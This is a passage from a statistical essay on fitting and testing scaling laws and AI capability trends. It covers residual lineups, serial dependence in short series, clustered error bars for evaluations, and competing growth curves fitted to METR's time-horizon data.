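Here n is the logarithm of the number of parameters divided by 40 million. Setting α₂ = 0 gives the Chinchilla formula. If α₂ is positive, the term falls faster and faster as models grow. The fitted α₂ was larger at higher fault rates. The paper's main claim, that models above a certain size lose a smaller share of their capacity to faults as they grow, depends on this bend.

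McCourt and colleagues then plotted the residuals of the new law with a band for run-to-run variation, and the residuals were about as large as the band. The experiment used two seeds for every combination of size, token budget and fault rate. One pair of runs gives a poor estimate of the noise, but each fault rate has about 52 pairs, enough to estimate the noise floor to within roughly 20%, provided the noise is similar across those pairs.

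An irreducible loss set too high would also bend the curve downwards. McCourt and colleagues fixed it at 1.55, the best value for the fault-free runs, and report that using 1.85 instead hardly changed any coefficient except α₁. More seriously, they chose the new term after seeing the residuals. Buja and colleagues warn against using the same data to confirm a visual discovery with a test tailored to it. Testing predictions on larger models withheld from the fit would give better evidence, but McCourt and colleagues estimate that extending the experiment to about 100 billion parameters would take around 10^26 operations.

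### Farseer and the white-noise requirement

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models and derived a new scaling law, Farseer. The Chinchilla formula had systematic errors on their results, particularly for the smallest and largest amounts of data. To find a better form, they took each model's loss and subtracted the loss of a model of the same size trained on √2 times as much data. This cancels the irreducible loss and everything else that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

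The differences fell in a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as data increased (R² = 0.98). Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore modelled the effect of data as B(N)/D^A(N), a power law whose coefficient and exponent both depend on model size.

The same subtraction works for the eight runs. The differences between neighbouring losses fall from 0.584 to 0.074, and their logarithms lie exactly on a line whose slope gives the true exponent of 0.15. But each difference contains the noise of two runs. With 1% noise in each loss, the last difference would be uncertain by about 37%.

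Besides drawing the straight plot, Li, Zheng and colleagues subtracted the fitted data term from every measured loss, which should leave a remainder that depends only on model size. For each size, they averaged the remainders and looked at the deviations from that average. If the data term is right, the deviations should be white noise, meaning random scatter with no pattern in model size or data. They report nearly normal white noise at every model size. Its amplitude shrank from 0.002 to 0.0004 as models grew, while the remainders were above 0.21.

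This is stricter than requiring a high R², but it can still miss a misfit. The deviations at each size average zero by construction, so a misfit can show up only when they are ordered by amount of data. Their shrinking amplitude is also a form of fanning, so the noise lacks the constant variance that white noise strictly requires.

Farseer's predictions outside the fitted range provide independent support for it. Their average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula, and the error for a model with 25.1 billion parameters was 0.47%.

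### Seeing patterns in noise and missing real ones

The main objection to visual checks is that people are unreliable judges of plots. They see patterns in random noise, which Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) call apophenia, and they overlook real patterns. Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial in a massive online open course*, asked 2,039 statistics students to judge by eye whether scatterplots showed a statistically significant relationship. On plots of 100 points, the students recognized only 47.4% of the significant relationships and called about a quarter of the nonsignificant ones significant.

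When the plots had 35 points instead of 100, students' odds of recognizing a significant relationship fell by more than half. Adding a best-fit line made them more likely to call a relationship significant, whether or not it was. Graphs of scaling laws usually include the fitted curve, so they may look more convincing than the points justify. However, the experiment used raw data rather than residuals, and some students may have seen a relationship without knowing how strong it had to be to count as significant.

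Experienced analysts can also miss errors in plots. Besiroglu and colleagues' residual plot barely showed the error in the unrounded Chinchilla parameters. In Yan and colleagues' replicate-calibration study, plots looked alike even as the measured error grew.

### The lineup protocol

Buja and colleagues proposed a test, modelled on a police lineup, that measures how far a visual judgement can be trusted. The analyst simulates 19 data sets from the fitted model, makes a residual plot of each, and places the real plot at random among these null plots. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the model is right, the viewer will pick the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05. The viewer does not need to specify in advance what pattern to look for.

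For a linear regression, the analyst can simulate null residuals by drawing independent normal noise, fitting the same regression to it and rescaling the new residuals to the same sum of squares as the real ones. All 20 plots in the lineup then have the same RMSE, so the viewer can judge the pattern of the residuals but not whether a misfit is large enough to matter.

When several people view the same lineup, Buja and colleagues calculate the p-value from a binomial distribution. If three of five viewers pick the real plot, the p-value is about 0.001. This calculation treats their choices as independent, but the viewers may all notice the same accidental oddity. If all five always picked the same plot, they would pick the real one by chance 5% of the time, as often as a single viewer would.

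*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) compared lineups with conventional tests. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two methods had similar power in simple cases, but lineups did much better when contaminated data violated the test's assumptions.

Li, Cook and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on residual plots, in which 443 people recruited online made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups. The real plots had 50, 100 or 300 points and contained either curvature or unequal variance of varying strength. Viewers could pick more than one plot, or none. To calibrate the p-values, the researchers also collected 720 evaluations of 36 lineups made up entirely of null plots.

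For the main comparison, they used lineups with evenly spread fitted values, each judged by 11 people. Conventional tests rejected the model in 69% of the lineups with curvature, and viewers rejected it in 32%. For unequal variance, the figures were 76% and 56%. With one exception, viewers rejected only models that the conventional test also rejected. But each conventional test is designed to detect a particular kind of defect. For example, the standard test for curvature, at its recommended setting, lost much of its power on a pattern with many bends.

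Li, Cook and colleagues conclude that conventional tests are too sensitive, because they often reject models for defects that nobody can see and that may have little practical effect. This argument is weaker for a curve that has to predict far beyond its data. In the eight-run example, 3% noise would hide the parabola's small residuals but would not improve its forecasts. Li, Cook and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to determine how large a departure is too large.

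### Lineups with dependent errors and only eight points

Their null plots assumed independent errors. If the real errors carry over from one run to the next, the real plot will contain slow waves that the null plots lack, and viewers may pick it out even though the curve is right. As with most significance tests, picking out the real plot is evidence that the curve is wrong, the errors are dependent, or both.

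A fair lineup needs null plots whose errors have the same dependence as the real ones. The analyst can simulate errors, each equal to a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new random noise, add them to the fitted curve, refit the curve and plot the new residuals. The refit is needed because fitting a curve to dependent data removes some of the slow waves in the errors. The nullabor package for the statistics language R has a function, described on the manual page *Null hypothesis*, that simulates null data from a time-series model.

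The analyst also has to choose the fraction. Estimating it from the residuals of the eight runs would count the U as dependence, so the null plots would contain similar waves and could hide the misfit. It is safer to repeat the lineup with several fractions, using new viewers each time, and report how strong the dependence must be before the real plot no longer stands out.

Eight points can be enough to reveal curvature if the measurements are precise. If the true trend is straight and the errors are independent, a U or upside-down U accounts on average for a sixth of the sum of squared residuals from a fitted line. The average share rises to about 30% if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the noise-free example, the U accounts for 99%, so the real plot would probably stand out in either kind of lineup.

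With independent noise of 5%, the U's expected share in the real plot falls to about two thirds. A null plot reaches that share nearly 3% of the time, so about 40% of lineups would contain at least one null plot with an equally clear U or upside-down U.

*Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that a lineup can compare the data with only a finite number of null plots. If five viewers each see a different set of 19, the data are compared with 95 null plots. If the viewers all judge the plots in the same way and all pick the real one, the p-value is 1/96, or about 0.01. More viewers and more null plots can make the judgement of these eight runs more reliable, but they cannot reveal a bend that the noise hides.

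## Whether serial dependence can be corrected with few points

A fair lineup and most numerical corrections for dependence require an estimate of how strongly neighbouring errors depend on each other. Time-series analysts usually estimate this dependence from the residuals, adjust the standard errors and keep using the same tests. The objection to doing this with a scaling law or a capability trend is that eight or ten residuals are too few to estimate the dependence from.

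### What eight dependent points are worth

The simplest model of serial dependence is first-order autocorrelation. Each error equals a fraction ρ of the previous one plus fresh noise, so errors k steps apart have a correlation of ρ^k. If n errors with variance σ² are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If they are dependent, every pair adds a term. A series has n − k pairs that lie k steps apart, which gives

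variance of the average = (σ²/n)·[1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)ρ^k]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. The effective sample size is n divided by the bracket. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, use the same formula for dependent training examples, though they print k/2 where k/n must be meant. In a long series, k/n is tiny wherever ρ^k is large enough to matter. The sum then approaches ρ/(1 − ρ), the bracket approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), and

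effective sample size ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Eight points with ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth about 8 × 0.5/1.5, or 2.7 independent ones.

This formula is only a rough guide for a scaling law, because it is a large-sample formula and applies to an average. The exact calculation for an average of eight points gives the equivalent of 3.2 independent points. For a line through eight evenly spaced points, the dependence raises the variance of the slope by 68%, equivalent to having 4.8 independent points, and the variance of the forecast at x = 10 by 77%, equivalent to having 4.5. Dependence affects the average most because a slow drift pushes many points in the same direction, whereas the slope depends on differences between points.

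Dependence also shrinks the residuals around a fitted line. With ρ = 0.5, an analyst who assumes independence would typically calculate a standard error of about 0.12σ for the slope, when the true standard error is 0.20σ.

### Why residuals hide their own correlation

The usual estimate of ρ multiplies each residual by the previous one, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared residuals. In short series, this estimate is too low on average. Kendall and, separately, Marriott and Pope showed in 1954 that the bias is about −(1 + 3ρ)/n when the analyst has to estimate the average of the series. Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR Models*, extended the result to series with a linear trend, where the bias is about

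−2ρ/n − 2(1 + ρ)/n = −(2 + 4ρ)/n

For n = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the bias is −0.5, so the estimate of ρ averages zero. The fitted line absorbs the slow movements in the errors, so the residuals cross zero more often than the errors do.

Van Giersbergen's formula is an approximation for large n, and his simulations used series of 25, 50 and 100 points, so it needs checking at n = 8. For a line fitted to eight points with ρ = 0.5, on average the products of neighbouring residuals sum to −0.04σ² and the squared residuals sum to 3.82σ². The ratio is −0.01, so the approximation works well here.

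| True ρ | Effective sample size (formula) | Effective sample size (exact, for the average) | Typical estimate of ρ | Standard error of the forecast at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | 1.06σ |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 5.1 | −0.13 | 1.24σ |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.00 | 1.41σ |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.9 | +0.13 | 1.48σ |

Fitting a more flexible curve biases the estimate of ρ further downward. Van Giersbergen notes that when the analyst adds a squared term, the part of the bias that comes from fitting the average and trend grows by half. A true ρ of 0.5 would then be estimated at about −0.19.

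The estimate of ρ also varies widely by chance. If the errors around a line are independent and normally distributed, the estimate from eight points has an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.26. When ρ = 0.5, the average estimate is less than one standard deviation higher. An analyst who sees an estimate of −0.1 therefore cannot tell whether the eight points carry as much information as eight independent points or about three.

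At n = 8, correcting the estimated correlation for its known bias doubles its random error. The formula gives a corrected value of twice the estimate plus 0.5, so the standard deviation rises to about 0.53, which is large for a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1. The corrected value can also fall outside those limits. For the straight line through the eight runs, the correction changes the residual correlation from 0.38 to 1.26.

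Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, developed a more careful correction. They simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 values of ρ and fitted a curve that converts a raw estimate of ρ into a corrected one. With 15 points, this reduced the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015, but the root-mean-square error rose from 0.263 to 0.286 because the corrected estimates varied more. With 30 points, the error rose only from 0.171 to 0.174. The simulated series had a constant average, which is easier to correct for than a trend. Their software requires at least ten points.

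Some researchers still find short series usable. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019) adapts the t-test to trials that follow a single patient over time, and its method also needs an estimate of ρ. Because the bias in that estimate is substantial in small samples, the paper uses an estimator by Fuller. Solanas and colleagues had compared ten estimators on series of 5 to 20 points and recommended Fuller's for series of ten or fewer with positive correlation. Even the best available estimator, though, may be too imprecise to correct a test.

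No estimator of ρ can also separate serial dependence from a trend that the fitted curve misses. *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 1996) lists an overlooked trend, linear or not, among the sources of serial correlation. *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend in hydrological series*, by Yue, Pilon and colleagues, reports simulations of river-flow records in which a trend distorted the estimate of the correlation, and correlation changed the variance of a common trend statistic. In the eight runs, the residual correlation comes entirely from the bend. The analyst therefore can't measure the dependence without the right curve, or test the curve without knowing the dependence.

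### What each correction needs

Generalized least squares transforms the data so that the errors are independent, then fits the curve. With first-order autocorrelation, the analyst replaces each result y_t with y_t − ρy_(t−1) and transforms the inputs the same way, so each error contains only the noise new to that point. The Prais–Winsten version keeps the first point by multiplying it by √(1 − ρ²). Since ρ is unknown, the software estimates it from the residuals, refits the curve, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

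The best recent evidence for this approach is *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (Linden, 2026). Linden simulated studies of a health policy with series of 10 to 100 periods, in which each error depended on the previous two or three. With strongly persistent errors and 100 periods, the Prais–Winsten 95% intervals contained the true effect 91–94% of the time. Assuming the wrong number of previous errors made little difference.

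These conditions were more favourable than those of a scaling law. Each simulated study had one treated series and four comparison series, and the method pools its estimate of the dependence across series. The errors also followed the kind of process the method assumes, around a trend of known form. Older work supports the method for moderately short series. Park and Mitchell (1978), in *Estimating the autocorrelated error model with trended data*, compared seven estimators on samples of 20 and 50 observations and recommended generalized least squares with an estimated ρ for important problems. But *Estimation of the Trend Model with Autoregressive Errors* reports that the usual tests for a trend are unsatisfactory for some strengths of dependence, and proposes better variance estimates.

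Generalized least squares barely changes the fitted line. *A Refined Efficiency Rate for Ordinary Least Squares and Generalized Least Squares* (Lee and Lund, 2012) shows that ordinary least squares is nearly as efficient as generalized least squares in long series. With eight points and a known ρ of 0.5, generalized least squares lowers the standard error of the slope by less than 4%. Its main benefit is an accurate standard error, which the analyst loses when the estimate of ρ is near zero.

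The Newey–West method keeps the ordinary line but calculates its standard error without assuming a particular kind of dependence. It uses the products of residuals up to L steps apart, with weights that fall steadily with distance. A common rule sets L by rounding 4(n/100)^(2/9) down to a whole number. For eight points, L is 2, and the weights are 2/3 for residuals one step apart and 1/3 for those two steps apart.

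On short series with a trend, the Newey–West correction can make the standard error less accurate. If the errors of eight points have ρ = 0.5, the true standard error of the slope is 0.20σ and the uncorrected estimate is 0.12σ. The Newey–West estimate is typically about 0.09σ, or 0.10σ with the usual small-sample adjustment. The correction lowers the estimate when it should raise it because residuals from a fitted line tend to be negatively correlated at the distances it uses, even when the errors are positively correlated.

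Longer series don't always help. In Linden's simulations with strongly persistent errors, Newey–West intervals contained the true effect 45–50% of the time at 100 periods, and the test rejected a true hypothesis 50–57% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The lag rule gives L = 4 at that length, but persistent errors probably remain correlated over many more steps.

The block bootstrap resamples blocks of consecutive residuals, adds them to the fitted curve and refits the curve each time. Each block preserves only the dependence within it, so the method needs many blocks, each longer than the dependence lasts. With eight residuals, an analyst could use four blocks of two, but these miss any correlation beyond one step. Two blocks of four preserve more of the dependence, but such a block can start in only five places, which allows just 25 possible resamples. If the curve has the wrong shape,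 the method also treats the resulting bend in the residuals as noise.

Thinning, which Gerlach and Altmann used on earthquake records, requires a series much longer than the range over which its points are dependent. When a law cannot be tested in full generality, Altmann suggests comparing several candidate curves and assuming that dependence affects them all similarly. This assumption is reasonable for curves with the same number of parameters. It is riskier when one curve has an extra bend, because that curve can seem to fit better just by following a slow drift in the errors.

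The last option is to treat a whole training run or model family as one unit. This requires independence between units but no model of the dependence within them. Suppose there are eight runs with 100 checkpoints each, and the errors of any two checkpoints from the same run have correlation r. The effective sample size for estimating an average is then 800/(1 + 99r), which is about 16 if r = 0.5 and approaches eight as r approaches 1. The trend line mentioned earlier runs through ten GPT models, five of which have GPT-4 in their name, so this method would leave at most six units. The method is safe but often leaves too few units to fit a curve and test it.

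An analyst with eight points can try a range of values for ρ instead of estimating it. In the table above, the standard error of the forecast at x = 10 rises from 1.06σ to 1.48σ as ρ goes from 0 to 0.75. If σ is known reliably from repeated runs, a conclusion that still holds with a 40% larger standard error doesn't depend much on the exact value of ρ. If σ is estimated from the residuals, the range of standard errors is wider, because serial dependence also makes the residuals smaller.

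### Spurious regression

These corrections assume that errors die out, but in some series they accumulate. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so a chance deviation never fades. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious regressions in econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 points each and regressed one on the other. The ordinary test at the 5% level showed a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs.

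They called such results spurious regressions. A common warning sign, named after their work, is an R² higher than the Durbin–Watson statistic. The straight line through the eight runs meets this condition, with an R² of 0.95 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.67, even though loss does depend on compute there. The sign means that the usual standard errors are untrustworthy, but it doesn't distinguish a random walk from a wrong curve.

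Time can be the unrelated variable. Nelson and Kang (1984), in *Pitfalls in the use of time as an explanatory variable in regression*, found that a random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44 when regressed on time, whatever the length of the series. Few people doubt that AI systems have improved, so the main risk for a capability trend is that its confidence interval is too narrow. Developers build each model on what they learned from earlier ones, so a lucky advance may shift all later results instead of fading after one or two releases.

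### How Farmer and Lafond calibrated forecasts from short series

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, faced the same shortage of data with the costs of technologies such as solar panels. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, which changes by a constant amount plus noise in each period. If K is the standard deviation of the noise in one period and the analyst estimates the drift from m changes, a forecast τ periods ahead has an error variance of

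K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the noise that will accumulate before the forecast date. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats in every period. With eight points, m is 7, and the standard error grows from 1.07K one period ahead to 2.07K three periods ahead and 3.74K seven periods ahead.

One short series is not enough to test this formula, so Farmer and Lafond pooled data on 53 technologies. They repeatedly fitted the model to a short stretch of a series, forecast later values that were already known, and divided each forecast error by the error size the model predicted. If the model is right, these scaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and forecasting distance. They found good agreement after allowing the noise in neighbouring periods to be correlated. They used the same correlation for all the technologies because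 a single short series gives a poor estimate of it.

The strongest argument that serial dependence can be corrected with few points is that information about it can come from many pooled series, not only the one at hand. This works only if the new series resembles the pooled ones.

Allowing for accumulated errors widens the forecast interval, but it can't supply an irreducible loss that the model leaves out, as the eight runs show. For the run at x = 10, the straight line with independent errors gives a 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.62, which misses the true loss of 1.76. A random walk with drift, without correlation between neighbouring steps, gives 1.10 to 1.80. This interval contains the true loss only because it is so wide, since its central forecast of 1.40 is 20% too low and below the irreducible loss. At x = 11, the random walk's upper limit is 1.72, below the true loss of 1.74.

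### Many checkpoints, few runs

Some scaling fits have far more points than runs. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, fitted power laws to the losses within a single training run to decide which kinds of text the model should see next. They discarded the first 500 steps and kept every tenth step from then on, so the first fit, at step 5,000, had about 450 points for each kind of text. By the end of a 60,000-step run, there were nearly 6,000.

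They thinned the losses to save time, not to make them independent. Each loss comes from a new batch of text, so part of its noise is independent, but a lasting deviation in the model's weights would affect hundreds of neighbouring points. This dependence does little harm in their application, because they refit the laws every 1,000 steps and need them to be accurate only a short distance ahead. But the same points would give far too narrow an interval for the loss of a different run.

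The 200 to 800 checkpoints behind each fit in *LLMs on the Line* come from several model sizes and seeds, so they carry more independent information than checkpoints from a single run. The researchers couldn't afford to train thousands of models, so they used checkpoints in place of separate models trained on less text, and they report that the extra points greatly improved the fits. But a checkpoint from the middle of a run differs systematically from a finished model, because its learning rate has not fallen as far as it would have in a shorter run ending at that point. Treating the run as one unit would widen the confidence interval without removing this difference. Choshen and colleagues found in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that checkpoints can still improve predictions, so the analyst should keep them in the fit but base the uncertainty on the number of runs.

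### Repeated answers are not new questions

Evaluations of finished models have the same problem inside each calibration point. Evaluators often ask a model the same question several times, or ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related answers as a unit. If s_i is the score of answer i, s̄ the average and n the number of answers, then

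clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²)·Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different answers in the same group. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Suppose a model answers four questions five times each, always getting three right and the fourth wrong, so its score is 75%. Treating the 20 answers as independent gives a standard error of 9.9 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0099. Clustering by question adds a term for the correlation between answers to the same question. To calculate it, we multiply the deviations from the mean score for every ordered pair of different answers to the same question. Each question has 20 such pairs, so each correctly answered question adds 20 products of 0.25 × 0.25, and the failed one adds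 20 products of 0.75 × 0.75. The total is 15, and dividing it by 20² gives 0.0375. The clustered standard error is therefore √(0.0099 + 0.0375), or about 22 points.

On real benchmarks, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one for RACE-H, 1.88 times for MGSM and 3.05 times for DROP. DROP's 9,622 questions about 588 passages therefore carry about as much information as 1,030 independent questions.

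Asking a model each question more than once reduces one source of uncertainty, the inconsistency of its answers. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance in the score, and asking four times removes half. More repeats can never remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the benchmark contains.

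Software now makes these calculations easy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that takes a table of individual answers and bootstraps whole groups of them. The paper cites Miller for the claim that allowing for repeated answers can more than triple the standard error, but Miller's factor of 3.05 is for questions that share a passage.

With few groups, even a correctly clustered interval is unreliable. In the example, one answer to each of four independent questions, with three right, would give a standard error of 25 points, so the clustered value of 22 is somewhat too small. The bootstrap interval is also unreliable. The bootstrap draws four questions with replacement, and 32% of its resamples contain no failed question, so the upper end of the interval is a perfect score.

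In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks and found that error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT) were too narrow, including the clustered kind. The usual error bars rely on the CLT, under which averages of many observations are approximately normal. With few observations they can fail badly. For example, a model that answers all of ten questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, though ten correct answers don't show that it can never fail. The paper recommends alternatives such as Bayesian intervals.

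Clustering also corrects only the error bar of a single model. When several models answer the same questions, their scores are still correlated, which can make comparisons between them more precise. If two models have equal standard errors and their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives the difference between their scores the same standard error as either score alone. Without the correlation, it would be 41% larger. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the models' scores. This effect largely cancels out when two models are compared, but it still shifts the level of the whole trend.

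### Data that would settle the matter

Repeating runs with different seeds gives an estimate of noise that doesn't depend on any fitted curve. If a laboratory trains each of the eight runs twice, the differences within pairs measure the noise, and the distances between the pair averages and the fitted straight line measure the misfit. An F-test rejects the line at the 5% level if the misfit variance per degree of freedom is more than 3.58 times the noise variance. For these runs, the ratio would be about 9 with 3% noise and just under 4 with 5% noise.

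Analysts can also use seeds to measure the dependence within a run. Suppose a laboratory trains one model five times with different seeds and records the loss at the same steps. Subtracting the average of the five loss curves from each leaves only that run's deviations, which show how many steps a chance deviation lasts. The analyst doesn't have to choose a formula for the loss, so there is no risk of mistaking a bend that the formula missed for dependence. Small models would be enough, provided that deviations fade at a similar rate in larger ones.

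Repeating a run with a new seed doesn't correct errors that all the runs share. If every run uses the same flawed data or the same poorly chosen learning rate, the repeats will give similar results that are all wrong in the same way. Independent runs at each scale are therefore better than branches from a longer run, and tuning each scale separately also helps.

Nobody can rerun the history of AI releases with a different seed, so the only option for capability trends is to pool series, as Farmer and Lafond did. Enough independent series are hard to find. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, residuals on different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.71. At that correlation, five benchmarks count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.71), or 1.3 independent series. Trends from other technologies are more independent of each other, but an analyst who uses their error distribution must assume that AI progress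 is about as predictable as progress in those technologies was.

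## Whether repeated capability evaluations can tell growth curves apart

Analysts have fitted exponential, faster-than-exponential and levelling-off curves to METR's time horizons and reported a good fit for each. The curves nearly coincide over the years that have data and then separate quickly, so the forecast depends heavily on which curve the analyst chooses.

### From task attempts to a doubling time

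*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's two-stage method. The first stage uses a success curve to estimate each AI model's horizon, and the second fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons to estimate the trend. A model with a one-hour horizon might, for example, complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

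Dividing ln 2 by the slope of the line gives the doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, it was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The interval comes from resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so it accounts for chance in which tasks the suite contains. It doesn't account for chance in which models companies released, or for the possibility that the trend isn't straight.

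Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single time horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks mainly shifts the trend's level.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend on a larger task suite. The table's last column uses each new doubling time to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

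| Models included | Doubling time, old suite (95% interval) | Doubling time, new suite (95% interval) | Growth per year, new suite | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

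The full series on the new suite still uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models. The March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, so the new doubling times are probably slightly too short.

METR reported an R² of 0.98 for a straight line through the full series. R² measures improvement over a flat line, which fits very badly when horizons run from GPT-2's two seconds to several hours. The fit supports an average growth rate over more than six years, but it is poor evidence about the current rate. The line with an 89-day doubling time follows recent models more closely, but it is fitted to at most 11 of them and has no published uncertainty interval. It also starts at the point where Kwa and colleagues already suspected faster growth.

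If a single exponential had held throughout, the estimates from the three windows would differ only by chance. The fall in doubling time from 196 to 89 days suggests that it didn't hold. But changing the tasks alone shortened the two recent doubling times by about a fifth. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, treats the update as confirmation that horizons now grow about tenfold a year.

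### AIC, BIC and leave-one-out scores

Analysts often compare growth curves with scores that penalize extra parameters. For a curve with k fitted parameters, n points and maximum likelihood L, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates how probable each curve is given the data, and it penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are eight or more data points. Analysts often convert a difference of D between two curves' scores into odds of e^(D/2) to 1 in favor of the curve with the lower score.

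Leave-one-out cross-validation measures prediction more directly. The analyst withholds each observation in turn, fits the model to the others, and takes the logarithm of the probability that this fit assigns to the withheld observation. The sum of these logarithms is called ELPD-LOO, and higher values indicate better prediction.

All three scores compare only the curves the analyst has listed, and mostly within the range of the data. In the eight-run example, the parabola beats the straight line by about 35 AIC points and predicts any single left-out run to within about 2%, yet its prediction at x = 10 is 13% too high. The usual versions of these scores also assume independent errors, so serial dependence can make a small lead look decisive.

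### Four growth curves with similar scores

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) compares growth curves by ELPD-LOO. It replaces METR's two-stage analysis with a single Bayesian model of all the task results. Each AI model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task, but it also varies among tasks that take humans equally long.

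The analysis fits four curves to ability over time. If the curve is linear, horizons grow exponentially, and if it is quadratic, they grow faster than that. Under a power law they can grow faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve levels off.

The growth curves' scores differ by at most about 6 points. For a single pair of curves, a lead of 6 in log probability would mean odds of about 400 to 1 if every result were independent. But with 14 or more AI models and 228 tasks, the score covers over 3,000 combinations of model and task, so the average difference is about 0.002 per combination. A few unusual tasks could produce the 6-point lead. Also, when the score tests a curve on one model's result on one task, the curve is still fitted to that model's results on the other 227 tasks, so the score barely tests whether the curve can predict the next AI model.

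The forecasts differ much more than the scores do. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% credible intervals.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

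The saturating curve almost never reaches even one month. A fifth curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date, was uninformative because the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

One of METR's researchers replied that the reanalysis had left out older data going back to GPT-2. He expected only the linear curve and a slightly faster power law to fit the whole series well. A refit to all the data didn't support this, because the curves' scores differed by at most about 3 points. But it showed a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a single smooth curve didn't fit well.

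They also gave different 80% horizons. The reanalysis distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from one picked at random from tasks of that length. Very hard tasks reduce average success more than easy ones raise it, so the horizon for a random task is much shorter. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was about 5 minutes for a random task and 110 minutes for a typical one. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes.

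The METR researcher answered that METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so its calculation is already close to the random-task version. The reanalysis's author conceded that METR doesn't calculate the typical-task version, but not that it calculates the random-task version. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. That model handles tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people separately from tasks whose lengths were estimated, so errors in the estimates don't count as differences in difficulty. This dispute is mainly about the level of the horizons, and a constant shift in level would not change the shape of their growth.

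### Residuals that are correlated in blocks

Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* gives direct evidence that METR's task results are not independent. He subtracted the success rates that METR's curves predict from the actual ones, then correlated the residuals between AI models and between tasks. Both sets of correlations formed blocks. Some groups of AI models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks had similar residuals across models.

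Ududec then built a different success curve by dividing each task into steps that must all succeed. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, an AI model completes about half of 69-step tasks. At 99.5%, it completes about half of 138-step tasks, so halving the failure rate per step doubles the horizon. His full version lets the risk of failure change during a task and vary between AI models and tasks.

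With this curve, the blocks of correlation between AI models disappeared, but those between tasks remained. The correlation between models therefore came at least partly from the shape of METR's curve. The correlation between tasks may come from the choice of tasks or from something both curves miss, and Ududec leaves this open. Until someone explains it, an analyst comparing growth curves should treat related tasks as a cluster, which would make a gap of 6 points look less certain.

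### Why modelling choices affect the end of the trend most

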